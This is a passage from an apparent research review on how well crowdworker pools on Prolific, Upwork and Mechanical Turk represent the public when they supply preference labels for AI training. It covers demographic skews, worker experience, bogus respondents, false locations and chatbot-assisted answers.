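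The results within age and education groups help explain why the quotas achieved so little. On knowledge questions, Prolific members aged 18 to 29 differed from other Americans their age by 0.15, while those aged 50 or over differed by 0.28. The gap was 0.13 for graduates and 0.27 for people with no more than a high school education. The older and less educated people who join Prolific know far more about technology than most people like them, so a quota or weight that increases their share gives more influence to the members who are least typical of their groups. Black and Asian members, by contrast, were almost as close to their own groups as the whole sample was to the public.

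These figures cover one subject in one country, so 0.05 doesn't measure Prolific's distance from the public on opinions in general. Trust in companies' handling of data doesn't divide Americans along party lines the way gun control does, and Stagnaro and colleagues' samples matched the public poorly on gun control.

### Attitudes to AI

Preference labels are judgments of an AI system's answers, so raters' experience with AI and opinions about it are relevant. In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute, which studies how people regard artificial minds, compared these by giving the same survey to two samples of Americans. It recruited 1,510 people with Prolific's representative option and 1,099 through Ipsos, Dynata and other market-research panels, with quotas for age, sex, region, race, education and income.

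The Prolific sample matched the census well on age and sex and fairly well on race, although only 8 percent were Hispanic, compared with 19 percent in the census. About 51 percent of the Prolific sample had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39 percent of the panel sample. The Prolific sample was also more liberal, averaging 2.83 compared with the panel sample's 3.14 on a five-point scale where 3 is moderate and higher scores are more conservative. Thirty-six percent of the Prolific sample and 22 percent of the panel sample had no religion or called themselves atheist or agnostic.

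The largest differences were in experience with AI. Sixty-four percent of the Prolific sample had talked with a robot or an AI, compared with 29 percent of the panel sample, and 31 percent worked with AI, compared with 19 percent. Only 16 percent of the Prolific sample reported none of the listed experiences, compared with 48 percent of the panel sample. Demographic quotas don't cover experience with AI, and Prolific's members are probably least representative of first-time chatbot users.

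Answers from the two samples differed significantly on 82 percent of the questions about AI, even after weighting to the census. People in the Prolific sample saw less risk in AI and expressed less moral concern for it. For example, 57 percent supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66 percent of the panel sample. *Chain of Alignment* had also found its Prolific participants more optimistic about AI, despite using different quotas.

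The researchers then tried to predict each gap from the samples' differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI, for the same purpose as the controls in Levay and colleagues' study. These traits accounted for only about 4 percent of the gap in moral concern and no more than 8 percent of the gap on any of the six measures.

On some measures, the traits predicted the opposite of the observed gap. The panel sample scored 45.6 on how much mind people attribute to AI, and the Prolific sample scored 40.6. Based on its members' traits, the Prolific sample should have scored about 2 points higher than the panel sample, but it scored 5 points lower, which leaves about 7 points unexplained. Recruiting Prolific members who had less experience with AI would therefore not have made the sample answer like the panel sample.

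The panel sample was also opt-in. Its quotas covered more traits, but Pew's comparison of online samples showed that respondents from such sources may say "yes" to everything. Some of the panel sample's answers look a little like that, with 17 percent saying that sentient AI already exists, compared with 11 percent on Prolific. But people who always said "yes" would also have claimed more experience with AI, and the panel sample reported much less. Careless answers might therefore explain part of the gap in opinions, but not the gap in experience. Two reputable sources disagree about what Americans think of AI, and comparing them can't show how far either one is from the truth.

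### Upwork

Much less is known about Upwork's freelancers, largely because each client selects its own raters. The makeup of the resulting pool depends on the countries the client accepts, the pay, the job description and which applicants the client chooses. For example, Anthropic's red-team freelancers were all in the United States, while most of the InstructGPT labelers were elsewhere.

Upwork commissions regular surveys of American freelancers, which have tended to find that freelancing is more common among younger workers and people with postgraduate degrees. But the surveys cover everyone who freelances, including photographers and truck drivers who have never used the site, so they are weak evidence about Upwork's own members and weaker evidence about the few who label data. The job description is probably a better guide to labelers' education, because an advertisement for fluent writers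 who can judge a chatbot's answers will attract mostly graduates in any country.

No published survey seems to have asked Upwork's freelancers about their party, ideology or faith and compared the answers with a national benchmark. The direction of the political skew among American freelancers is hard to guess, because young graduates lean Democratic but self-employed people often lean Republican.

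The skews found among American workers may not hold for international teams. Mechanical Turk and Prolific both have too few religious Americans, but a team recruited mainly in the Philippines and Bangladesh, two very religious countries, could easily be more religious than the American public. Freelancers need to be compared with the public in their own country. A platform's reach also varies by country. *Polling Across Borders* compares samples from two survey companies, Lucid and Morning Consult, in six countries, including India, Nigeria and the Philippines, and reports that the share of very frequent survey-takers varied greatly between countries.

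Upwork has one advantage for developers who want to know about their raters, because clients deal with each rater directly. A short voluntary questionnaire on politics and religion would provide better information than anything now published about the site.

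## Checking how experienced the workers are

A rater pool can match the public on age, education and politics and still be unusual, because its members may have spent years answering questions for researchers and companies. Quotas don't correct for this, because the census doesn't record how often Americans have taken part in psychology experiments or compared chatbot answers.

### What "experienced" can mean

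A non-naive worker has already seen the same task, or a very similar one, and may answer differently as a result. Researchers can check for this by asking workers afterwards whether they had seen the task before, or by matching worker ID codes across studies. This is separate from the total number of tasks a worker has done, which platforms count automatically and buyers often use as a filter. Neither measure shows whether someone relies on the work for a living, which researchers can learn only from a survey, such as Hitlin's, that asks about hours and income. Paolacci and Chandler (2014) describe mixed motives, with some workers reporting that they needed the money for basic expenses and others that the tasks were fun.

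A worker can be experienced in one of these ways but not the others. Someone with 5,000 approved image-tagging jobs may never have compared two chatbot answers, while a student who does a few studies a month may have seen the same moral dilemma three times. A filter that requires 1,000 approved jobs would admit the first person and exclude the second, regardless of which one the buyer wanted.

Asking workers what they have seen before is the easiest method and the least reliable. *Brain power* (Boyes, 2016) quotes psychologists who warn that self-reports miss some people who took part earlier, including some whose answers changed a lot as a result. Careless respondents cause the opposite error by claiming to have seen everything.

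### How few workers supply how many submissions

In 2014, a research team reported on pooled records from 132 batches of academic tasks on Mechanical Turk, with 16,408 submissions from 7,498 workers. The busiest 1 percent of workers supplied 11 percent of the submissions, and the busiest 10 percent supplied 41 percent. The 75 busiest workers averaged about 24 submissions each, while those outside the top tenth averaged between one and two. The formula for the effective number of raters gives about 2,500 for these 7,498 workers.

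The team then surveyed 300 American workers. The busiest tenth of workers in the pooled records made up about a quarter of respondents, although they didn't report spending more time on the site than other workers. They seem to have been better at finding academic studies, and were especially likely to follow particular requesters. They were also more often alone and less often watching television or chatting while they worked. Only seven of the 182 researchers who had used Mechanical Turk named repeat participation as a concern.

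A second experiment separated practice at one task from general ability. It used the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. One hundred workers took the original test and a new version with the same structure but unfamiliar questions. Workers who had done more of the team's earlier studies did better on the original questions (a correlation of 0.23) but hardly any better on the new ones (0.04). Experience had apparently taught them those particular questions without making them more reflective. The experienced workers were no more or less likely than others to answer at random.

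Labeling projects face the same problem if they reuse their entrance tests. A high score may show that a worker has taken the test before or read about it. *Upon Repeated Reflection* notes that most worker forums discourage revealing details of experiments, but that solutions to the bat-and-ball problem are easy to find online. Only about 13 percent of the workers in the 2014 survey had ever seen forum users discuss the contents of a study. The workers were much more interested in pay, however, so they would have good reason to discuss an entrance test that leads to weeks of paid labeling.

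### How many workers a laboratory could reach

In *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) estimated how many workers a researcher could reach. They used capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals. Their estimate of 7,300 was far below the 500,000 registered workers Amazon advertised, a figure that had made repeat participation seem unlikely.

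Suppose someone catches five fish in a murky tank, tags them and puts them back. The next day she catches four fish, and one has a tag. If a quarter of the second catch has tags, then probably about a quarter of all the fish do, so five tagged fish imply a tank of 20. In general, if the first catch is n₁, the second is n₂, and m animals appear in both, the estimated population is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

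On Mechanical Turk, worker IDs served as the tags. Stewart and colleagues describe two researchers who posted surveys from separate accounts in spring 2015. The first survey reached 9,950 workers, the second reached 3,014, and 1,839 people took both. The formula gives

9,950 × 3,014 / 1,839 ≈ 16,300.

The simple formula assumes that nobody joins or leaves between catches and that everyone is equally easy to catch. If the same keen people turn up both times, m is too large and the estimate is too small. For their main analysis, Stewart and colleagues used a version that allows for arrivals and departures. They applied it to 114,460 sessions that 33,408 workers completed for seven laboratories between January 2012 and March 2015. The average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any three months, and half of them would be gone after about seven months. Dropping the most frequently caught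 workers raised the estimate for all seven laboratories together only from 11,800 to 12,400.

A laboratory that ran eight studies of 1,000 people each in one quarter would therefore have needed more workers than it could reach. It also couldn't count on those workers being new to other laboratories' studies, since 36 percent of the workers took part in studies at more than one of the seven laboratories.

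The figure of 7,300 covers only the workers one laboratory could reach. Difallah and colleagues estimated that the whole platform had more than 100,000. They also estimated a longer half-life, 404 days, perhaps because people can stop taking one laboratory's studies without leaving the site. Newcomers were common by either estimate. According to CloudResearch's *How Many Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers Are There in 2019?*, more than half of the American workers who took tasks through its service in each of the previous three years were new to the platform. The company has a commercial interest in showing that the pool isn't exhausted, but a half-life of seven months would imply even faster turnover.

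The size of the batches in which a buyer posts work affects who does it. Stewart and colleagues found that the smallest batches drew on a population of about 3,400 workers and the largest on about 11,400. Higher pay did not enlarge the population. The likely reason is that the most active workers watch for new tasks and take the good ones first, so others see only the tasks that are still open afterward. A buyer who releases comparisons in many small batches will probably get the same quick workers each time.

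### What repetition does to answers

In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes*, Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues (2015) had people repeat 12 experimental tasks a few days, a week or a month after first doing them. The average effect, measured as Cohen's d, fell from 0.82 to 0.63, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The sample needed to detect an effect grows with 1/d², so a researcher using repeat participants would need about 70 percent more people than one using first-time participants.

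The effects shrank most when people got a different version of the task the second time. Someone who reads about a medical program first in terms of lives saved and later in terms of lives lost can notice that the choice is the same and answer consistently. But the researchers had no direct evidence of why the effects shrank. Practice, further thought and a wish to perform well are all possible reasons.

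Earlier exposure does not affect every task. Zwaan, Pecher and colleagues (2017), in *Participant Nonnaiveté and the reproducibility of cognitive psychology*, tested nine well-known effects in perception, memory and language, and found that repeat participants showed them just as strongly. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* (2019) accepts that there are theoretical reasons to worry, but describes demonstrations that earlier exposure changed behavior on Mechanical Turk as rare. Most people may learn nothing even from heavy repetition. In an experiment described in *Upon Repeated Reflection*, 62 people worked through 110 problems, 50 of them variants of the bat-and-ball question. Thirty-eight were wrong throughout, 14 were right throughout, and only 10 improved.

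People who know what an experiment is about can't easily decide to remember a word better, but they can change their minds about a moral or financial choice. Comparing two chatbot answers seems closer to making such a choice, especially when the answers differ in tone or values. Chandler and colleagues' results are therefore probably the better guide to preference labels, though neither experiment included preference labeling.

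### Mechanical Turk and Prime Panels

A 2019 study can be used to compare the effects of exposure with those of who is in the sample. Researchers gave the same tasks to 474 American workers on Mechanical Turk, all with at least 100 completed jobs and a 95 percent approval rating, and to 782 Americans from Prime Panels, which draws on market-research panels. Everyone first took a short screening test on synonyms of common words. On Mechanical Turk 94 percent passed, compared with 68 percent on Prime Panels. Prime Panels members who failed the test stayed in the study as a separate group. The benchmark in the table is the American National Election Studies.

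| | Mechanical Turk | Prime Panels, passed | Prime Panels, failed | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported seeing the Cognitive Reflection Test before | 79% | 19% | 30% | – |
| Reported seeing the trolley dilemma before | 61% | 11% | 24% | – |
| Reported seeing the disease problem before | 25% | 7% | 21% | – |
| Passed all four later attention checks | 90% | 78% | 45% | – |
| Average age | 36 | 46 | 42 | 50 |
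| College degree or higher | 65% | 52% | 43% | 27% |
| Republican | 20% | 29% | 31% | 29% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 39% | 17% | 7% | 13% |
| Black | 9% | 7% | 14% | 13% |
| Hispanic | 8% | 7% | 12% | 18% |

In the trolley dilemma, people are more willing to save five lives by diverting a runaway trolley toward one person than by pushing someone in front of it. The gap between the two versions was 58 percentage points among Prime Panels members who passed the screening test, 42 points among those who failed it, and 48 points on Mechanical Turk. Without screening, the gap on Prime Panels would have been closer to the one on Mechanical Turk, but because some members answered carelessly rather than because they already knew the dilemma.

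The researchers then removed the Mechanical Turk workers who had seen the dilemma before, and the difference from the screened Prime Panels group was no longer statistically significant. However, the gap among the 173 remaining workers was 51 points, so most of the original 10-point difference remained, and the smaller sample made it harder to rule out chance. Those who had seen the dilemma did show a smaller effect, even after controls for age, education, marital status and race, but exposure may not explain the whole difference. On the disease problem, the choice between lives saved and lives lost, people who had seen it before answered no differently.

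The makeup of a sample can also weaken an effect. In another experiment, Prime Panels participants reported more opposition to abortion when they first considered God's view of it. Mechanical Turk workers did not, probably because so many of them were not religious. A researcher who saw only the weak effect on Mechanical Turk could wrongly attribute it to the workers' overexposure rather than their beliefs.

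Removing the people who failed the screening brought the Prime Panels sample slightly closer to the benchmark on age, but it raised the share of graduates from 49 to 52 percent and lowered the share of Black participants from 9 to 7 percent. Some of these changes may not be real, since people who click at random also give random answers about themselves. But a vocabulary test will exclude some chatbot users who read less well.

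### Experience across ten online panels

Krefeld-Schwalb, Sugerman and Johnson, in *Exposing Omitted Moderators*, examined whether experience is a moderator, a trait that changes the size of an experiment's effect. They ran five studies with more than 11,000 people from ten online panels and one student laboratory. They asked participants whether they had seen each task before. They also measured reasoning ability, attentiveness (by response time), and accumulated knowledge (by education and, in later studies, vocabulary).

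Mechanical Turk's workers were far more experienced than the average participant, by 1.33 standard deviations, while Prolific's were about average and more attentive. (In passing, the paper gives 7,300 as the number of active workers on all of Mechanical Turk, which misreads the estimate for a single laboratory.)

Experience made some effects larger and others smaller. The default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option, was 0.76 on Mechanical Turk and 0.29 on Prolific. The framing effect, measured with the disease problem, was 0.31 on Mechanical Turk and 0.96 on Prolific. Across all the data, more experienced people showed larger default effects and smaller framing effects, while more attentive people showed the reverse. So Mechanical Turk's workers weren't simply worse participants who weakened every result.

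The framing result conflicts with the 2019 study, where exposure to the disease problem made no difference, and with the comparison of nine platforms, where the wording had similar effects in every sample. The 2019 study had only about 110 exposed workers on Mechanical Turk, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The nine-platform result is harder to dismiss, so it remains uncertain how much experience changes the framing effect.

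In the last of the five studies, adding the four traits to the analysis reduced the differences between panels by 80 percent. The traits explained more than age, gender and education did, so matching two rater pools on demographics may not make them interchangeable. Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues also found that more experienced participants were worse at identifying which version of a task they had just read, as one would expect if they had started to skim.

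### What carries over to preference labels

The most plausible benefit of experience is that workers pay more attention. The busiest workers in the 2014 survey reported fewer distractions, and Mechanical Turk workers passed more attention checks than Prime Panels members. But Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues found Mechanical Turk workers less attentive than average, and Cambridge Judge Business School reports substantial inattention even among workers with the "Master" qualification, a 98 percent approval rate and 1,000 approved jobs. All these findings come from surveys and experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about preference labeling.

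More consistent labels would be valuable. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, describes tests in which random errors in simulated raters' labels caused most of the overoptimization, where a language model keeps gaining reward-model score while its answers stop improving. But selecting for consistency can also change the labels' content. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from real human feedback data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). The majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. This implies that the inconsistent annotators' errors leaned in one direction instead of canceling out, though the study tested consistency, not experience.

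Experienced raters may also have learned what requesters approve. Projects select for raters who agree with the requester. *Safe RLHF* (2023) required annotators to match the research team's answer keys at least 90 percent of the time, and a quality-control team then reviewed each finished batch. Raters whose income depends on passing such reviews have an incentive to work out what the reviewers like. The selection is documented, but the idea that raters' preferences move toward the reviewers' over time is an inference from those incentives.

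A requester may want raters to learn its taste. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes projects in which raters extend the designers' own judgment from those in which their labels are independent evidence. It places Anthropic's early work, which defined "helpful" loosely, in the second category. A rater who has absorbed the guidelines suits the first kind of project, but in the second kind that rater's labels are less independent, so the dataset contains fewer separate opinions than it seems to.

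Habit is the least studied of the three possibilities. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labeling on a rater's preferences among the field's open questions. The work is certainly repetitive. *AlpacaFarm*'s instructions offered raters 25 cents per comparison, with 15 comparisons to a job and about 20,000 to finish in two weeks. If 20 people had shared that equally, each would have made 1,000 comparisons, at about a minute apiece. Raters might naturally fall back on shortcuts, such as choosing the longer answer or the one with headings. The larger default effects among experienced participants suggest that experienced raters might also choose whatever the screen makes easiest, such as the answer on the left. Both are guesses about preference labels, but a buyer with the right data could check them.

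Experienced raters still have advantages. *Safe RLHF* found in early consultations that workers could struggle to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and provided guides with examples. A newcomer may need many comparisons to learn the distinction, and a model trained on their early labels could pick up their confusion. Experienced workers are also easier to find again. A year after the 2014 team's survey, 44 percent of its participants answered a follow-up, compared with 75 percent of the busiest tenth of previous workers. This makes it practical to have the same people judge some pairs twice.

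The case for hiring experienced workers is strongest when the task has a right answer, such as checking a calculation or a citation. It is weakest when the buyer wants to know what ordinary users like, because someone who has read 10,000 chatbot answers may be tired of phrases that a first-time user finds friendly. Very frequent participants are also concentrated on the less representative platforms, so hiring for experience can make the demographic skew worse.

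### What to ask a vendor for

Vendors can supply more than a general assurance that their raters are "experienced". Prolific has let researchers filter participants by the number of studies they have completed since at least February 2016, when Damer (2016), in *New prescreening filter*, announced the option. A buyer should ask for:

- how many preference comparisons each rater had made before the project, counted from the vendor's records, and separately how many jobs of any kind
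- which earlier labeling guidelines each rater had worked under
- the date and order of every label, so that a rater's first hundred can be compared with the last hundred
- how often the vendor has reused its entrance test, and whether raters could retake it
- the rules for rejecting work, and any feedback raters received about their choices
- a set of repeated pairs, with the two answers in reversed positions, to measure each rater's consistency
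- roughly how many hours a week raters label, and whether it is their main income
- a few hundred pairs that people new to preference labeling have also judged

The last item is the most direct test. Suppose that experienced raters choose the longer answer in 64 percent of 400 pairs and newcomers choose it in 56 percent of the same pairs. Chance would seldom produce an 8-point gap if every label came from a different person. But with only ten raters in each group, one or two people who strongly prefer long answers could produce it, so the buyer should check whether the gap remains when each rater is left out in turn. The newcomers should also be similar to the experienced raters in age and education, or the comparison will mix the effects of experience and of recruiting different people.

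## Checking whether workers are who they say they are

Almost everything known about a platform's members is self-reported. In a survey described in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), Mechanical Turk workers said they frequently lied on demographic questions. Workers may lie to protect their privacy or to get more work, and those who don't read the questions will give wrong answers without lying. Some of these errors make a platform look more skewed than it is, while others hide a skew.

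### Traits invented to qualify

Many surveys admit only people with a particular trait and begin with a question that reveals which trait it is. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, gives the example of a questionnaire that asks whether people regularly go skydiving, crochet, brew beer at home and so on. Someone who has to get past this question to earn 67 cents has a good reason to tick every box. Langer also describes an institute that didn't believe the results of its own opt-in study of Orthodox Christians, in which more than a quarter of those who identified as Macedonian Orthodox were supposedly Black or Hispanic.

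Platforms such as Prolific make it harder to qualify for a study by lying, because members fill in a profile before they know which traits the study will require. But they can still guess which groups are in demand and claim to belong to one.

When workers invent traits, they usually make a scarce group look larger than it is. Suppose a buyer wants 100 raters aged 65 or over and the platform can supply only 70. If 30 younger workers claim to be that old, the pool will appear to meet its quota but have 30% fewer older people than the buyer wanted.

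### How random answers inflate a rare group

Careless workers can distort a profile even if they have no reason to claim a particular trait. If a share f of the pool answers at random, p is the true share of everyone else with some trait, and q is the chance that a random answer claims it, the survey will report a share of

(1 − f) × p + f × q.

Suppose that a group makes up 1 percent of the sincere respondents, that 4 percent of the pool clicks at random, and that the question is a yes/no one. The survey will report

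0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 50 = 2.96 percent.

The group looks three times its real size, and about two-thirds of its apparent members are people clicking at random. A buyer who invited only this group to label data would get mostly random labels. The same 4 percent clicking at random would not change the measured size of a group that makes up half the pool.

Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results, especially for young people* describes a February 2022 survey that asked an opt-in sample whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Almost no American is, but 12 percent of adults under 30 said yes, as did 24 percent of people who claimed to be Hispanic, compared with 2 percent of everyone else. If the bogus respondents chose "yes" or "no" at random, about as many would have said "no" as "yes", so nearly half of the people who claimed to be Hispanic were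 bogus. If they said "yes" to everything, about a quarter were.

Bogus answers can also lead to alarming news reports. In a December 2023 opt-in poll, 20 percent of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. The next month, Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, word for word, and 3 percent of adults under 30 agreed. The opt-in poll also found that 48 percent of young adults thought abortion should always or nearly always be illegal, compared with 23 percent in Pew's survey.

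Bogus respondents may claim to be young or Hispanic because researchers often look for people in those groups. They may also simply answer "yes" when a survey asks whether they are Hispanic. On a platform with too many young members and too few Hispanic ones, such as Mechanical Turk, these false claims would exaggerate the excess of young members and hide part of the shortage of Hispanic members.

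### Pew's test of three screening methods

Pew later tested how well pollsters can remove these respondents. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a survey of 11,114 American adults from Lucid, conducted from November 14 to 19, 2024, without demographic quotas. Pew let everyone finish the survey, so Mercer could work out how each screening method would have changed the results.

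The four trap questions were about things that almost nobody has done. Ten percent of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6 percent said they used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up. Altogether, 18 percent failed at least one trap question.

The second method was a commercial prescreening service from CloudResearch, which asks a few short questions and checks the respondent's device and location. Nearly half of respondents failed it, most often because they answered an open-ended question poorly.

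For the third method, Pew asked respondents for their names and addresses and looked them up in a voter file, a commercial database of nearly all registered voters. Only 49 percent agreed to give their details, and Pew matched 73 percent of those, or 36 percent of the original sample.

| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents kept | 11,114 | 9,151 | 5,745 | 3,977 |
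| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| The same, Hispanic respondents | 13% | at most 2% | 3% | 18% |
| Average advantage of being listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Harris's lead over Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

Voter-file matching made the data worse, even though it seems the most rigorous of the three methods. Most of the people it removed were honest respondents who didn't want to give a pollster their address. Only 3 percent of those who refused said "yes" to ten or more questions, compared with 12 percent of those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a voter record, though the details may have belonged to someone else.

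A rater who tends to pick the first option listed would also affect preference labels, by favoring whichever chatbot answer came first.

Bogus answers can hide a political skew, as the reported votes show. Before screening, Trump and Harris were tied at 48 percent, close to the real result, in which Trump won 50 percent. This was partly luck, because the sincere respondents leaned toward Harris while the bogus ones disproportionately said they had voted for Trump. In an earlier Pew study that asked about the 2020 election, respondents who said "yes" to nearly everything claimed to have voted for Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many bogus respondents simply name the winner. If so, a survey of past votes will understate a platform's Democratic lean after a Republican victory and overstate it after a Democratic one.

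These figures are more relevant to surveys of a whole platform than to labeling projects that gave raters a writing test.

### False locations and shared accounts

A task restricted to the United States can still attract workers from elsewhere. In *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues (2020) checked the internet addresses of 24,930 respondents to 38 Mechanical Turk surveys from 2013 to 2018, all limited to Americans with approval rates of at least 95 percent. In the summer and fall of 2018, about 20 percent of respondents had a foreign address or used a rented server that hid their location. The share had already exceeded 15 percent in April 2015.

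Amazon required people who signed up from the United States to give bank and tax details, but a foreign worker could get around this by having an American relative open an account, opening one while visiting the country, or buying one from a resident.

Americans protecting their privacy were probably a minority of the Mechanical Turk workers who hid their location. In a survey of 576 workers in August 2018, Kennedy and colleagues found poor-quality answers from 3 percent of those with ordinary American addresses, 24 percent of those hiding their location, and 32 percent of those with visible foreign addresses. Party and ideology are closely related in the United States, and their correlation in the survey was 0.86 among workers with ordinary American addresses but only 0.45 among those hiding their location. The lower correlation would be expected if many of the workers hiding their location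 didn't know American politics or weren't reading the questions.

Impostors of this kind make a platform's political skew look smaller. Suppose that 45 percent of the real Americans on a platform are Democrats, 15 percent are Republicans and 40 percent are neither. If impostors make up a fifth of respondents and choose among the three options at random, the survey results will show about 43 percent Democrats and 19 percent Republicans, a ratio of 2.3 to one instead of the true three to one. Impostors could instead exaggerate the skew in age. Indian workers were younger than American ones, so any who posed as Americans but gave their real ages would have made the American workforce look younger than it was.

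Jaffe, Moss and colleagues (2026), in *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, traced most of the bad answers to people outside the United States, although many researchers had assumed they came from automated programs, or bots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, they tested workers who had a history of poor data by showing them pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant (brinjal in India). Ninety-six percent of these workers gave the Indian names. The researchers also interviewed suspicious participants by video and found Facebook posts offering Mechanical Turk accounts for sale. One of the researchers, Leib Litman, cofounded CloudResearch, which sells protection against such people, but Kennedy and colleagues had also found very few bots.

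This no longer applies to Mechanical Turk, but it affects how far to trust old datasets described as "US only". Anthropic relied on the same sign-up rules in its early projects and also checked workers' writing. That check would have excluded many people who knew little English, but not fluent speakers abroad.

One person may also control several accounts. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found that 41 percent of their Mechanical Turk participants in summer 2025 had closely related internet addresses, while none of their Prolific participants did. Related addresses don't prove that the accounts had the same owner, but duplicates can greatly reduce the effective number of raters. If 40 accounts contribute equally and one person controls ten of them, the effective number is

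1 / ((10/40)² + 30 × (1/40)²) ≈ 12.

The demographic survey would still show 40 raters, ten of them with whatever traits that person had invented.

### Answers written by a language model

A worker with an accurate profile may still submit answers written by a chatbot. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) used keystroke records and a program trained to recognize machine-written text to estimate that Mechanical Turk workers had used language models for 33 to 46 percent of the summaries they submitted. Later that year, in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated a rate of about 30 percent on a summarizing task. Asking workers not to use language models and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

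Newer studies of survey participants have found much lower rates on Prolific than on Mechanical Turk. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analyzes keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants. Xu and Malkin looked for repeated copying and pasting, and asked participants whether they had used AI. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave AI detection tests to participants on seven platforms. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) checked 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for signs of automated software.

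| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, May–July 2025 | People whose keystrokes didn't fit their answers | – | Prolific, about 9% |
| Xu and Malkin, July–August 2025 | Repeated copying and pasting, or admitted AI use | 84% | Prolific, 8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five AI tests | 41% | Prolific, 6%; five others, 9–20% |
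| Gordon and colleagues | Automated software | 11–16% | At most 1% on any platform |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish between people who get help from a chatbot and AI agents, which are programs that complete a survey on their own. Gordon and colleagues' main check was for automated software, so it would miss a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer. The other studies could flag both people using chatbots and AI agents. Most of the 6 to 9 percent on Prolific may therefore be real people getting help.

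Some of those people may also be innocent. Zhang and colleagues gave the same tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4 percent failed, which was not a statistically significant difference from the Prolific sample. Xu and Malkin's 8 percent was four people out of 50. A looser measure can give a much higher figure. Rilla and colleagues report in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that 45 percent of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, but people copy text for many reasons.

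Prolific has a commercial interest in low estimates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it funded Gordon and colleagues' study and created the detection tool they used. But Zhang and colleagues, and Xu and Malkin, also found far more suspicious answers on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific, so that finding doesn't depend on Prolific-funded research.

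None of these studies measured preference labeling, and most of their methods rely on typing. A rater can copy two answers into a chatbot, ask which is better and click on its choice without typing or pasting anything into the labeling page. But Xu and Malkin's results suggest that careless clicking may be the bigger problem. In their study, 67 percent of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91 percent of other participants. The leading chatbots all got it right, so the suspected users had apparently used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest themselves.

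If raters from different groups let the same chatbot choose, their labels will become more alike, and a developer may wrongly conclude that demographics don't matter. On other questions, AI answers can exaggerate a platform's difference from the public. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the suspicious responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

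### What identity checks and repeated questions catch

Platforms say they check government IDs, phone numbers, IP addresses, devices and payment details. These checks can stop one person from opening multiple accounts and make it harder to lie about age or country, but they can't confirm a member's party, religion or attitude to AI. So even on a platform that checks identity carefully, data on politics and religion are less reliable than data on age.

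Identity checks at sign-up also don't show who is using an account later. Verasight's *Solving the existential threat of large language models to online survey research* describes a stricter system, which requires an American phone number, details that match public records, a consistent location, and answers that don't change implausibly between surveys. This should catch many bought accounts. But 8.6 percent of Verasight's participants failed Zhang and colleagues' AI tests, perhaps because a real person with a real phone number can use a chatbot. Requiring a match in public records may also exclude honest people who aren't in them, as voter-file matching did.

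Repeating a demographic question catches people who can't remember what they said. Kennedy and colleagues asked workers for their year of birth at the start of a survey and their age near the end. Someone clicking at random will almost never give an age that fits a randomly chosen birth year, but will give the same answer to a repeated yes/no question half the time. When a question is repeated in a later survey, traits that don't change are best, since an honest person can switch parties or get a raise in between. Repetition won't expose someone who always tells the same lie, or an AI agent that has a record of its earlier answers.

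Detection software also makes mistakes. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that its test for AI-written answers wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of genuine ones. If 5 percent of answers in a pool came from AI and the software caught them all, about a tenth of the flagged answers would still be genuine, and the proportion would be higher if it missed some. A buyer who rejects every flagged rater will lose some honest ones.

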